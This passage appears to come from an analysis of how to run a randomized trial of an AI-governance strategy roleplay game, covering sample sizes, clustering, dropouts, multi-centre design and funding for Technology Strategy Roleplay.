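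| Effect (standard deviations) | Students per arm if independent | Students per arm in groups of ten | Groups per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 93 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 176 | 256 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 394 | 572 | 58 |

Half a standard deviation is a large effect to expect from four hours of play, especially when it is measured six months later and compared with a good seminar. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, a trial with ten groups per arm will probably miss it, so a null result would be evidence against a large benefit but not against a modest one.

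The correlation of 0.05 is also an assumption. A group whose game ended in war may share a gloomier view than one whose game ended in a treaty, and at a correlation of 0.10 the trial would need 13 groups per arm. Dropouts also raise the number of groups needed. If a fifth of the students miss the final test, the researchers should start with at least 11 groups per arm.

The test needs fewer students if each one also works through a similar policy case before the training. If scores on the two cases have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier score removes 36% of the variation in the later scores, and the number of students needed per arm falls from 93 to about 60. The extra case would take only 45 minutes of each student's time.

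Measuring later choices takes more participants than measuring marks, because a yes-or-no answer carries less information. Suppose 20% of readers would choose the governance workshop and the exercise raises this to 35%. Detecting that increase takes about 138 students per arm if they are independent, or about 200 per arm if they are in groups of ten. A trial designed around the policy case could therefore give only a rough idea of whether conduct changes.

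### Why one cohort isn't enough

A doctoral centre with twenty students could form one group that plays and one that reads. Even if the students' results were independent, a trial this small would detect an effect of half a standard deviation less than one time in five.

A study with only two groups also couldn't separate the effect of the exercise from that of the particular session. If the players did better, the cause might be an excellent facilitator, a lucky treaty or one classmate who explained everything well. Adding students to the same two groups wouldn't solve this, so the researchers need more sessions, preferably with different facilitators.

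Five centres could provide the trial's ten groups per arm in two years if each ran one cohort of twenty students a year and split it into a playing group and a reading group. Each centre should assign its own students at random, so that a centre with unusually strong students contributes equally to both arms. All five would need the same reading list, game rules and tests. They should agree on the analysis before the first session, and somebody who didn't design the game should carry it out.

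The ten sessions are manageable, since the three senior facilitators ran 11 of the listed games in 2023. Money is a bigger obstacle. Technology Strategy Roleplay raised £8,745 from its charitable activities in the 18 months to April 2024, compared with £222,940 in donations, so a trial would almost certainly need a grant.

A laboratory could adapt the same design for its staff. Google DeepMind has co-designed a game about how AI may affect science and society, according to the essay in The Living Library, so at least one frontier laboratory is interested in the method. Instead of offering a workshop, the laboratory could record whether participants ask for a wider review before a release. Staff would need a firm promise that their managers won't see individual results, or they may ask for reviews just to look responsible.
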